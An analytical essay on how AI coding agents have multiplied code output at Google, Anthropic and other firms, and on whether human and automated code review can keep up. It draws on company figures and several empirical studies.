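This account describes one team's experience, gives no measurements, and comes from the blog of a Google division that sells AI tools. It is still useful evidence, because a company promoting such tools has little reason to invent a story about them breaking the main code. It is unclear how common the problem is at Google. *Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, analysed 1,110 comments by Google engineers from the third quarter of 2025. Code review was among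 the four activities they mentioned most when describing how AI had affected their work, so AI is changing how engineers review as well as how much they have to review.

### The possible range of Google's review load

If the 75% share is accurate and colleagues still review every change at their old speed, the time they need for review depends on how much of AI's code is extra. If AI wrote only code that developers would otherwise have written themselves, they would still need 3.2 hours a week, the average at Google before AI. If all of AI's code was extra, they would need 12.8 hours. The actual figure is probably somewhere between, but the 10% gain in velocity from 2025 is too old to show where.

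Even if the total amount of code stays the same, AI adds to the checking because authors have to read what an agent wrote, whereas they already know what they typed themselves. If the author reads each AI-written line once and a colleague reads every line once, each unit of code needs 1.75 readings at an AI share of 75%, compared with one before AI. If the total amount of code has also quadrupled, the company needs seven times as many readings as before. Authors can do their share in the time they save on typing, but their colleagues save no time on reviews unless AI also makes them faster at reviewing.

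Google could settle much of this by publishing the number and size of the changes each engineer merges and the hours reviewers spend on them. Its review tool already recorded enough data for Sadowski and colleagues to estimate those hours in 2016.

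## Anthropic: eight times as much merged code per engineer

Google publishes AI's share of its code but not the total amount of code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, has published figures for both. They appear in *When AI builds itself*, a 4 June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how much AI already speeds up AI development.

### Lines merged, and Claude's share of them

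From 2021 to 2024, the number of lines of code an Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting code for an engineer to copy and paste. It rose faster in 2026 as the models worked for longer without supervision. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

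The essay's introduction compares today's output with the years 2021 to 2025, but the later text compares it with 2024. If the baseline included 2025, when output was already rising, growth since 2024 would be more than eightfold. The 2024 baseline is probably right, since the later text describes the trend year by year. Anthropic also published the figure almost four weeks before the second quarter ended.

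Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. By May 2026 it was over 80%. Anthropic's executives had been giving a higher number, 90% or more, which a footnote explains includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% covers only lines merged into production code. It is also somewhat low, because Anthropic's system for tracing code to Claude misses some of it, and the remaining lines include files that other programs generated, not just code that people typed. Both numbers could therefore be right, but they are easy to confuse, and The Decoder used the higher one in its headline about the essay, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

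Because Anthropic gives both the share *a* and the total T, the formula used for Google also yields the amount of code from other sources:

h = T × (1 − a) = 8 × 0.2 = 1.6

If Anthropic credited exactly 80% of its merged code to Claude, the remaining code per engineer would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are surely not writing more code by hand than they did then. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code for more than two months. Most of the uncredited code is probably generated files and work by Claude that the tracing missed, so Claude's true share may be well above 80%. The 1.6 figure is rough because it combines a multiple for the typical engineer with a share for the whole company.

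### The dispute over 90%

The 90% figure began as a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. The Information took the prediction to cover the whole industry and found developers sceptical when the six months were up, although one start-up founder thought 90% was believable for the parts of a website that users see.

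Amodei defended the prediction as true of Anthropic. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked about it, Amodei added that this held on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists reported the claim without the qualification.

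Ryan Greenblatt disputed it that October in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He thought that AI wrote about 50% of the merged lines across the company, and 90% on only a minority of teams. The share would be closer to 90% if single-use scripts counted too, but few people hearing the claim would think of those. He guessed that the prediction would come true for Anthropic between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after it was made.

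Greenblatt's estimate has held up well. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic's own measure was "over 80%", and the gaps in its tracing could account for the other ten points. Amodei was therefore wrong about the date, though by months rather than years. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written for the prediction's first anniversary, reached a similar view and concluded that Amodei had mainly been too glib, although the quotation had originally been saved for mockery.

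Greenblatt also asked Anthropic to publish the share officially and say exactly what it counts. Anthropic partly did so in the June essay, but it gave no line counts that an outsider could check, and it has reasons to prefer high numbers. It sells Claude Code, and three days before the essay it announced that it had confidentially filed for a share offering (Anthropic, 2026). PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, cited the 80% and the eightfold growth as evidence of the company's strength. Huxiu's *Anthropic万字爆火长文的三个判断，以及一个值得警惕的阳谋* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recommends believing the trend but treating the multiples with caution until a third party verifies them, which seems about right.

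The newest figure comes from the public version of the filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. According to the headline of a French report on it, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code. The implications for reviewers depend on how that share is defined. If it is the share of merged lines, and the amount of code from other sources hasn't changed, then total output has doubled again since May. If it is the executives' broader measure, output may not have grown at all.

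### Why eightfold overstates productivity

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so engineers have no incentive to pad their code. Claude may still add unnecessary lines. One developer commenting on the LessWrong version of Greenblatt's post had often seen small changes where comments, tests and overcautious error handling took up five times as many lines as the core logic. Another had seen what looked like AI-written code in which three quarters of the entry points for other programs were unused.

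Some of the growth is also work that nobody would have done before. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post summarised a later Anthropic staff study, in which employees put 27% of their work with Claude in this category. It included interactive charts and other nice-to-have tools. Such work may be worth doing, but it adds to what people must review without replacing anything they used to review.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Employees in the earlier staff study had reported a gain of 50%, and Greenblatt had guessed that engineers were less than twice as productive.

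Anthropic thinks fourfold is somewhat too high. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording of the question or their own biases. METR, which ran the experiment with 16 open-source developers, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The respondents also had to imagine working without AI, and some had probably not worked without it for a year or more.

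If we nevertheless take both multiples at face value, each unit of useful work now involves about twice as many lines of code as in 2024. The comparison is loose because the poll covered researchers and asked about a world without AI, whereas engineers in 2024 already had chatbots. But it shows why a productivity figure shouldn't be used to estimate the review load.

### An eightfold load

If review speed and review hours stay the same, eight times the output creates eight times the load. A team that used half of its review hours in 2024 would now need four times the hours it has. To keep the load steady, review speed multiplied by review hours would have to rise eightfold.

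Anthropic doesn't publish its engineers' review hours, so Google's average before AI, 3.2 hours a week, will have to stand in. At 200 lines an hour, the lower end of the range for careful review, an engineer gets through 640 lines a week in that time. Eight times as much is 5,120 lines, which an engineer could review in any of these ways:

| Review hours a week | Share of a 40-hour week | Speed needed, lines an hour |
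|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 8% | 1,600 |
| 6.4 | 16% | 800 |
| 12.8 | 32% | 400 |
| 20 | 50% | 256 |
| 25.6 | 64% | 200 |

Reviewers can't absorb the growth through speed alone, because they would have to read 1,600 lines an hour, well past Smart Bear's outer limit of 1,000. Spending more hours on review could help more than one might expect. An engineer who hardly types any more could perhaps find 12.8 hours a week, which would bring the speed down to 400 lines an hour, still at the edge of careful review. But this works only if she used to read 200 lines an hour. If she already read 400, every speed in the last column doubles.

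The table also leaves out authors' own reading. If authors read every line Claude writes, as in the Google example, they read 6.4 times the 2024 amount and their colleagues read 8 times that same 2024 amount, for a total of 14.4 times.

In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. At the 39 minutes per change implied by Google's old medians, reviewing 800 fixes would take 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. An engineer who spent the whole month reviewing them could have given each one about 12 minutes. Many of the fixes were probably alike, which would make them quicker to check. Anthropic doesn't say who reviewed them or how.

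The essay connects the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If an engineer spends 3.2 hours of a 40-hour week on review, output can rise to at most 12.5 times its old level (40 / 3.2), because review would then fill the whole week even if writing code took no time. An eightfold increase is already close to that limit.

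Anthropic's figure counts only merged code, so none of it is waiting in a queue like the million lines at the financial firm. But the company says human review has become a bottleneck, which suggests that Claude could produce even more code than engineers merge. Engineers merged as much as they did partly with the help of automated review.

### Claude as a reviewer

By June 2026 an automated Claude reviewer was checking proposed changes at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before they could merge. The company had begun selling a version of this tool three months earlier, and its announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), describes the tool in the most detail. When a developer opens a pull request, several agents search it for bugs in parallel. They then check the suspected bugs to rule out false alarms, rank the rest by severity, and post one overall comment and notes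 on particular lines. A person still has to approve the change. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

In the announcement, dated 9 March, Anthropic said code output per engineer had grown 200% over the past year, which means it tripled. This is hard to reconcile with eightfold growth by the second quarter. If output in March 2025 was still near its 2024 level, it must have risen from three times that level to eight times within about two months. Output had probably risen somewhat by March 2025, which would make the later jump smaller, and Anthropic says that growth steepened in 2026. The announcement doesn't define output, so Anthropic may also have measured it differently.

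The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. The 16% figure suggests that review had been shallow but doesn't prove it, because small and simple changes often need no comment. In the Cisco study, 39% of reviews found at least one defect, but the changes reviewed there were probably much larger.

The rise to 54% is weak evidence about human reviewers, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether the figure includes the tool's own comments. It probably does. The tool finds something in 31% of pull requests with fewer than 50 lines and in 84% of those with more than 1,000, so it could bring the total to 54% without any person writing more comments. If the figure covered only human comments, overstretched reviewers would have had to more than triple the share of changes they comment on. Automated review has spread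 to nearly every change at Anthropic, but it is unknown whether people now examine the code more or less closely.

The tool reports an average of 7.5 issues in the large pull requests, or at most 7.5 per 1,000 lines, and 0.5 in the small ones, or at least 10 per 1,000 lines. Reviewers at Cisco found 32 defects per 1,000 lines, though under a broad definition of a defect. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be higher because busy engineers may ignore doubtful findings without marking them.

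The best evidence that the tool catches important bugs is a retrospective test described in the June essay. Anthropic looked at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. People and tests had already missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement. But the test doesn't show that the tool can replace human reviewers, because it didn't measure how many of the bugs they caught would have been missed by the tool.

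Catching a third of the bugs that people miss doesn't make up for the growth in output. If bugs per line and the share that people catch had both stayed the same, eight times as much code would mean eight times as many missed bugs, and removing a third of them would leave 5.3 times as many as before. Many Anthropic employees think that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good, so bugs per line may have fallen since then. But even if the code is equally good, the tool would have to catch seven of every eight bugs that people miss to keep the number reaching users at its 2024 level.

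The third may also be too optimistic for the code Anthropic writes now. According to the essay, the company's engineers wrote the faulty code in the test, whereas Claude now writes most of the code the tool reviews. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss some of that model's mistakes. Anthropic could check this by repeating the test on incidents caused by Claude's code.

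## A software company that set out to double its pull requests

Anthropic has published how much code its engineers merge, but very little about how closely people review it. A study by He and colleagues measured both at another company each month from January 2024 to April 2026. Halfway through that period, the company told its engineers to double their output with AI.

### The target and the company

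The company, unnamed under the research agreement, has several hundred engineers and sells an online platform that other businesses use to support their customers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

The company paid for AI coding tools with no limit on users or tokens. Developers had used Cursor since that February, and most started using Claude Code after the announcement. By April 2026 the average developer who submitted pull requests was using $856 worth of Claude Code a month. Few companies give their engineers such favourable conditions, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

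The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, excluding those from automated accounts. Most of the results come from the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, because the method compares each developer with their own past. According to the tools' logs, 451 of these 564 used Cursor or Claude Code at some point and 113 never did.

### From 21 to 44 pull requests a month

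From January to April 2025, before the company announced its target, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure counted merged pull requests and included engineers who produced nothing that month. By that measure, output grew 2.31-fold. The company met its target about two months early, although output had barely changed when the target was announced.

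Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and output per developer to 2.09 times, so the number of active developers must have grown by about half (3.1 / 2.09 ≈ 1.5). New recruits don't explain the rise per developer, because output rose 2.3-fold among the 246 developers who were active throughout the study.

The pull requests also got bigger. The median size rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the target and 12,505 in April 2026, 2.4 times as many.

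### How much of the doubling came from AI

The raw doubling includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the year. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't isolate the effect of AI either, because the early adopters opened far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they had the tools.

He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting with Claude Code, a rise of 50%, while those coworkers' output rose by 20%. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, or a gain of 25%. Because developers started in different months, the researchers aligned the data by each developer's starting date. Output was flat in the months before developers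 started, which makes it less likely that they took up AI because they were already speeding up.

By this method, AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up gradually with use. Multiplying the baseline of 21.2 pull requests a month by 1.46 gives about 31. The remaining 13 or so came from whatever raised output across the whole company in the same months.

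Some of that remainder may also be due to AI. If automated approval let everyone merge faster, for example, the method would count the gain as a change over time rather than an effect of AI. The comparison group also wasn't free of AI, since 36 of the 113 developers who supposedly never used it had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. Both problems would make the estimate of 1.46 too low. But developers also chose how heavily to use the tools, and someone who is having a productive month will use more AI whether or not it helps. He and colleagues therefore describe the gradual part of the gain, which is the larger part, as an association.

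The estimate also depends a good deal on the statistical method. A simpler model, which averages the effect over all the months after a developer starts, gives a gain of 42%, or 22% with stricter controls for calendar time. When the researchers compared adopters only with people who hadn't started yet, the average gain fell to 18% and was no longer statistically significant. They think this figure is too low, because output rose steeply across the company in early 2026 and this method counts none of that rise as an effect of AI. They are probably right, but the study is much stronger evidence that AI raised output than it is of the size of the increase.

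The closest comparison is at least consistent with it. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. They estimated that, for the same amount of coding time, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used Copilot most than in weeks without it.

At He's company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separately stored code projects) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Banks and insurers that run on decades-old programs should probably expect output to less than double.

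The difference between 1.46 and 2.09 hardly matters to reviewers, who have 44 pull requests to review where they used to have 21, whatever the cause.

### Whether developers gamed the target

The number of lines of code grew faster than the number of pull requests. If developers had met the target by splitting their work, each pull request would have shrunk and the number of lines would have stayed flat. Some of the growth in lines may just be wordier AI code, since the average pull request touched no more files than before.

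Developers could also have padded the count with easy maintenance, such as updating other people's packages. To check, the researchers sorted pull requests by title and branch name. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's maintenance pull requests had grown 1.9-fold, about the same as all pull requests (1.8-fold), while bug fixes had grown 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold. But a third of all pull requests fitted no category, and AI tools write tidier titles than people do, so some of the apparent growth in features and fixes may just be clearer labelling.

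Longer hours explain a little of the gain. The average developer was active on about 15 days in April 2026, up from 14, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase, He and colleagues calculate. Most of the increase came from developers opening 2.5 pull requests per active day, up from 1.4.

These checks rule out the crudest tricks, but they can't show whether the new features were worth building. A developer under pressure to raise the count might build a marginal feature that would otherwise have stayed on the task list, and that feature would pass all the checks. He and colleagues suggest comparing the company with similar ones that adopted AI without announcing a target.

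### Who reviewed the extra pull requests

The number of people reviewing code grew 1.5-fold, about as fast as the number writing it. The company seems to have gained reviewers because it gained developers, not because it moved anyone from writing to reviewing. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

Human reviewers did not keep up. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with at least one written comment from a person, which He and colleagues call substantive, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals stayed near 50%.

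These percentages are shares of very different totals, so they don't show how the amount of work changed. The table sets the number of pull requests before the company set its target at 100, which makes the April 2026 total 310, and applies each percentage to its own total.

| | Before | April 2026 | Growth | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× | 2.1× |
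| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9× | 1.9× |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9.0× | 6.0× |

People at the company did about 1.7 times as many substantive reviews as before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each did only about 1.1 times as many on average. Nearly all the growth in pull requests was in those without a substantive review, which rose fourfold, from 61 to 245. Pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

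This calculation assumes that the earlier shares and the earlier volume refer to the same months, and the shares varied before the target. The share of merged pull requests that received substantive review had peaked at about 48%. Starting from that peak, the number of substantive reviews per reviewer would have fallen by about a tenth. In either case, that number changed little while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

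The records of individual reviewers show the same pattern. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but by the end was giving roughly twice as many silent approvals. Three a month seems very low, though many people review only occasionally, which pulls the median down. The pattern suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for close reading, or at least a fixed willingness to do it, and approved the rest without comment.

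Some of those silent approvals may have followed careful reading, especially where the AI reviewer had already pointed out the faults. But developers elsewhere, interviewed by Newman and colleagues, described less careful reviews. One said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and another said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". In the same study's survey, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted writing, and 13% felt it less often. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found about half as many human comments per thousand lines as in early 2024.

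AI-authored pull requests were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests of similar size that the same developer submitted in the same month. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests were labeled AI-authored, which left few others for comparison.

### How many lines each reviewer faced

The amount of code each reviewer had to read grew faster than the number of pull requests, because pull requests also got longer. Their median length rose from 35 to 61 lines, a factor of 1.74. Multiplying this by the 2.07-fold growth in pull requests per reviewer gives 3.6 times as many lines per reviewer.

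That figure overestimates the growth in total lines, because medians can't be multiplied this way to get a total. The average developer's output in lines grew 2.4-fold, and authors and reviewers increased at about the same rate, so lines per reviewer must also have grown about 2.4-fold. The two figures differ because small and medium-sized pull requests grew much more than the very large ones, which contain most of the lines. Very large changes often include generated files that nobody reads closely, so the lines that need a person's attention probably grew between 2.4-fold and 3.6-fold.

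Even the lower figure takes the load past what people can check in the time they used to spend. Suppose each developer reviews as many lines as they write, with one reviewer per change:

- Before the target, 5,246 lines a month was about 1,200 a week. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, that takes 3 to 6 hours.
- In April 2026, 12,505 lines a month was about 2,900 a week, which takes 7 to 14 hours.

The first workload was already at or above the 3.2 hours a week that Google's developers averaged reviewing code in 2016. The second exceeds every weekly budget calculated earlier from pre-AI review hours.

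He and colleagues had no record of the hours people spent reviewing. Newman and colleagues surveyed people at a large company in the summer of 2026, and the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. These answers are self-reported and come from people who had recently commented on code, so they may be too high. If they are roughly right, developers at some companies spend much more time on review than Google's developers did ten years ago. That still isn't enough for many of them, since 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder since AI-assisted writing began, while 22% said it had become easier.

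### Waiting times

After the company set its target, AI-authored pull requests that went through human review took longer than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The time to a first human review was about 15% longer, and the time from that review to a merge was 20% longer. The AI-authored pull requests received 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

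He and colleagues conclude that the code wasn't worse, since worse code would have needed more rounds of review, and that human review had become the bottleneck. The number of rounds is good evidence for the first conclusion. The second is less certain because the time between first review and merge also includes the time developers take to reply to reviewers, and a developer with several agents at work and twice as many open pull requests may take longer to reply on each one.

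He and colleagues tracked the waiting time, counted from the first commit, above which a merged pull request was among the company's slowest tenth. This threshold rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. It fell because a smaller share of pull requests received a substantive human review. Among those that did, the threshold rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

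Late in the study, the company also began letting AI systems review and approve some changes on their own. Because it deploys all its pull requests automatically, customers may now receive some code that no one but its author has read, and an author who delegates to an agent may not have read all of it either.

Automated review saves people time, but it also creates work for them. AI reviewers wrote about half of the comments on the company's pull requests, and somebody has to decide which of those comments matter. In open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

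### Why flat revert rates are weak reassurance

If human review had been preventing serious mistakes, one would expect more of them after review declined. He and colleagues looked for this in several ways and found little sign of it. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before. The revert rate, the share of changes that developers later undo, stayed flat or fell slightly. AI-authored pull requests were also less likely to be reverted than the same developer's other pull requests.

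They also checked whether developers had to go back and repair AI-written code. Within seven days of merging an AI-authored pull request, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging one without the AI label. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The difference of about half a point is well within chance, so developers were busier in general after merging AI-written code, not just with bug fixes.

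He and colleagues claim only that this makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. Developers may give AI the safer tasks, which would make its record look better than it is. Reverts and merges are also crude measures, taken over a short period, and they don't capture customer-facing failures or code that gradually becomes harder to change. The researchers couldn't see which files each pull request changed, so they couldn't link a fix to the change that caused the bug.

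The test for follow-up fixes has two further gaps. It counts only fixes by the same author within two weeks, so it misses a bug that a colleague repairs or that a customer reports three months later. It also compares AI-authored code with other code at the same company. If thinner review let more bugs through in both, the comparison would show no difference. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind of work, but the study doesn't show whether AI helped developers clear a backlog of old bugs or there were more new bugs to fix.

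With 3.1 times as many pull requests, even a flat revert rate means 3.1 times as many reverts across the company.

One optimistic explanation is that AI reviewers caught the problems people no longer looked for. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. Using its five highest-ranked comments, the best model from February 2026 identified 47.7% of the bugs, and the best model in July identified 71.9%. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private code of one large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the system. The data on the company that set the doubling target end in April, so its AI reviewers probably performed closer to the February level than the July one.

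The same test found that AI reviewers did relatively well on severe bugs and reliability problems, while people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Replacing human reviewers with AI could therefore keep the revert rate flat for a year while the code slowly becomes harder to maintain. This is speculative, but it fits the evidence at least as well as the view that nothing was lost.

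Alternatively, human review may never have had much effect on reverts. An early study of three open-source projects had linked low participation in review to more defects after release. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) repeated the analysis on the original data and on data from the Chrome browser, and could not reproduce the result. A module's size, past defects and number of authors predicted later defects well, and adding information about review barely improved the predictions. If the same is true at this company, the revert rate would have stayed flat however little people reviewed, and it is almost no evidence of whether automated review is an adequate substitute.

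It would also mean that any losses are mainly in the other benefits of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code, which He and colleagues did not measure. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, respondents agreed by 62% to 19% that their review exchanges with authors now feel less like mentoring. But they were almost evenly divided on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code (43% agreed and 38% disagreed).

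## Two large studies: where the extra code goes

Two studies by economists cover many more developers than work at the company with the doubling target. Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code from over 100,000 developers on GitHub ended up in released software. Chen and Stratton examined what happened in review to the extra code at several hundred companies.

### From lines of code to releases

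Developers often try a new tool when starting a busy stretch of work, so comparing their output before and after would attribute the extra output from the busy stretch to the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with another developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Someone who first used Claude Code on 10 June 2025, for example, would be paired with a developer who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. The researchers measured how much each person's output changed from their earlier average, and counted the difference between the two changes as the effect of the tool.

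The researchers used data from a year earlier for comparison because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving any trace in public code. Comparing developers within the same year would partly have meant comparing AI users with each other. But the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years. To see how much this matters, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. Buying GitHub's paid subscription had no lasting effect on the number of commits. Adopting Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on any machine, was followed by 23% more commits. Adopting interactive agents was followed by 109% more, so most of that increase is probably due to the agents.

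The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
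| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3× |

The combined column adds the separate effects. For lines of code, 1 + 2.28 + 7.41 + 6.58 gives 17.3. But the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the study did not follow anyone through all three steps. The 1.3 for releases excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves.

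The effects shrink at each step from code to finished software. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Wordier code can explain some of the growth in lines, but not why pull requests grew more than three times as much as releases.

These percentages overstate how much more code there is to review, because the study averages them over people. A developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Among developers who adopted agents, the least active quarter had made 0.4 commits a week and increased that by 217%, while the most active quarter had made about 21 and increased that by 62%. Weighting the four quarters by their number of commits gives a rise of about 70% in the total, not 109%. The total number of lines probably grew by much less than 741% for the same reason.

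The estimate for releases is the least certain. It covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, so it excludes anyone whom AI helped to publish for the first time. The rise was also gradual, with no jump at adoption, although this would be expected if software takes months to finish. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but by about zero among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. The researchers note that Claude Code users may simply have been more skilled.

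Two of the three researchers, Demirer and Musolff, are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, sells Copilot and supplied some of the data. The results don't favor Microsoft, since they show a larger effect for a competitor's tool and only modest gains in released software.

Some released software also finds no users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The new apps may be worse, or people may have time to try only so many.

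### Why unlimited code would raise output by only 26%

To explain the shrinking effects, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with further effort. Their main result is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without extra wheels. At high values, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

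A single stage with equal weights shows how little substitution 0.25 allows. Let X be the amount of code coming in, H the human effort at this stage and Y the output:

Y = (0.5·X^-3 + 0.5·H^-3)^(-1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Suppose AI then increases the code while human effort stays at 1.

| Code coming in (X) | Human effort (H) | Output (Y) |
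|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 8.4 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.68 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 8.4, as interactive agents did for the average adopter, raises output by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. As X grows, the first term in the formula shrinks towards zero, and the second limits Y to 0.5^(-1/3), or about 1.26. The last row shows that people are the scarce input. With twice the code, 50% more effort raises output from 1.21 to 1.68, far more than any amount of extra code could.

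The version of the formula that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their data gives incoming code a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, which raises the limit for a single stage to 1.59. But code has to pass through five stages to reach a release, and each one reduces the gain. By the same formula, unlimited code at the start would increase releases by only about 9%.

Interactive agents did better than that, with 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to autocomplete alone, because autocomplete only helps with writing code. When they applied it to interactive agents, it predicted only about a third of the actual growth in files, commits and pull requests. They attribute this to agents also helping at later stages, for example by summarising changes for the reviewer. If so, the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work after the code is written.

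The study didn't measure code review, so the 0.25 is not an estimate for review. The effort at each stage also includes coordination and design decisions, and AI may supply part of it. A project could publish few releases because its developers haven't agreed on what to build. The model also assumes that the elasticity and the weights are the same at every stage, which is unlikely. The researchers call the model highly stylised and offer the 0.25 as suggestive evidence that the inputs are hard to substitute for one another.

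The most important assumption is that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this but hold effort fixed to keep the model solvable. Chen and Stratton's data show how much effort companies actually moved.

### Longer waits at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton got their data from Jellyfish, which makes software that companies use to monitor their engineering teams. The software combines records from GitHub, calendars, AI tools and Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks, called issues. Jellyfish checked the paper for confidential information but had no say over its conclusions.

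Companies adopted AI agents at different times, partly because legal checks and trials took longer at some than at others. This lets Chen and Stratton compare the change at a firm that has just adopted agents with the change over the same months at firms that haven't yet. The method assumes the two groups would have changed in the same way without agents. It measures the effect on a whole firm, including engineers who ignore the new tools, which is one reason its estimates are smaller than those in the GitHub study.

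The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, covers 445 million recorded events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, sets out its estimates for firms that adopted agents:

| Outcome | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
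| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
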